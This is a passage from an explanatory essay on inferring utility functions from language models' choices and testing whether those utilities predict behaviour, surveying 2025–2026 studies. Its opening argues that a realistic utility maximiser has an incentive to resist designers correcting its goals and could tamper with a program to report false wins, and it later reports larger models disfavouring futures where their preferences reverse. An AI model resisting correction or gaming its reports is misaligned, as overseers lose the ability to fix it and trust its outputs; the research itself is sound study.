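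Realistic scoring gives the agent an incentive to resist designers who try to fix an error in its original utility function. If they meant it to learn its goals from people over time, it has an incentive to stop learning and keep its current goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and it doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program to make it report wins.

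### Utilities fitted to language models

Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so researchers have to infer one. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times.

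They then treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, the model picks the better outcome 76% of the time. The size of a utility difference therefore comes from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern method it comes from which gambles the agent accepts, so it was an open question whether expected values of the fitted numbers would mean anything.

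Larger models' choices increasingly fit a utility function. The fitted utility of a lottery came closer to the average of its prizes' utilities, and preference cycles fell below 1% in the largest models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option a little over 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested derived utility directly with 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to either of two final ones. In larger models, the scores for the starting situations were close to what a value function would give, as if the models valued working hard because it can lead to a promotion. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, under which hard work made promotion less likely.

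Some of the fitted numbers seem to depend on what a model believes will happen next, like the traveller's 0.5 for $3. The main list includes items such as receiving $500,000, which are presumably valued for what they lead to. Reading the whole list as a record of what a model ultimately values would therefore be a mistake.

The best-known findings are exchange rates between lives. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people and estimated that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. A realistic agent would do the same, though the researchers say this doesn't indicate that current models actively resist changes to their values.

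### What the fitted numbers depend on

Forcing a model to choose between "A" and "B" can hide whether it is indifferent between two outcomes or unable to compare them. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference and average over the two orders, which makes the utilities fit much better. But a model that couldn't compare the outcomes, like Jane with her £10 and her coin tosses, might answer the same way.

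The setting also affects a model's choices. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models favour equal splits when dividing money, but choose differently when the social context is hidden. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple readout of two models' internal activity, trained to predict which tasks they choose. The readout scored harmful tasks below harmless ones when the model was the normal assistant, and above them when it was playing an evil character. A fitted utility function may therefore apply to a model only in a particular role.

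Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that beliefs also complicate inferring preferences from choices. Suppose a model declares a patient ill. If it thinks the chance of illness is 30%, it must regard a missed illness as at least 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the chance is 60%, the ratio could be as low as 0.67. The researchers therefore asked models for their probabilities separately before estimating their preferences in four diagnosis tasks. The preferences inferred from decisions described the models' actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

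Models can show coherent preferences when they have to carry out the tasks they choose, as well as when they answer hypothetical questions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models this way and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

### Do the utilities predict conduct?

Models' preferences predict their advice well. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ranked 72 organisations and other entities by five models' preferences, then asked the models which of two a user should donate to. The rankings from preferences and from advice correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. This is a modest test, because recommending one of two recipients is very similar to preferring one.

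Effort is a harder test of a fitted utility. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect better work.

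Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation. But we would also expect their result, in part, from a utility maximiser. In three of their four categories, the prizes were lives saved, so even a low-ranked prize was presumably better than nothing. A model that loses nothing by making an effort should do its best for either prize. Fitted utilities have no natural zero, so a ranking can't show which prizes are worth working for. Quality did fall when the prize was a harmful cause. This explanation is weaker for the fourth category, political policies, because a model might prefer that nobody fund a policy it ranks low.

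Evidence from longer tasks is thin and mixed. Slama and colleagues found no sign that models did better on complex agentic tasks when success would benefit an organisation they preferred. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which models tried to send bitcoin through a tool that always returned an error. The models made more attempts for recipients they had said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude and Gemini tried hardest when they could pick the recipient themselves, even though the experiment also assigned them the same recipients. So something besides the value of the outcome also affected their persistence. The task also repeats one decision, whether to try again, and needs little planning.

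*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) keeps the utility of outcomes separate from the value of an act. Three language models played games, such as contributing to a shared fund, for one to five rounds with a scripted partner. The researchers scored each step by the change in utility it produced. With no discounting, these changes add up to final utility minus current utility, by the same cancellation that makes reward shaping safe. The researchers also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last move, and random lapses, so that these wouldn't distort the estimated preferences.

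In 15 one-shot tests, ten established and five designed for the study, the models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and another player's. In the games, they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. Later choices can't explain the difference, because it also appeared in the final round. In that round, the function fitted to the tests predicted lower payoffs for the models than they actually received. But functions fitted to play in one game did help to predict play in the others, so behavior in a similar situation was a better guide than answers to the one-shot tests.

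A model may also fail to act on values it has worked out. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that navigate simple grid worlds described in text. The agents often represented the value of actions more reliably than their behaviour suggested. An observer who assumed that an agent always chose the move it valued most would mistake some of its errors for preferences.
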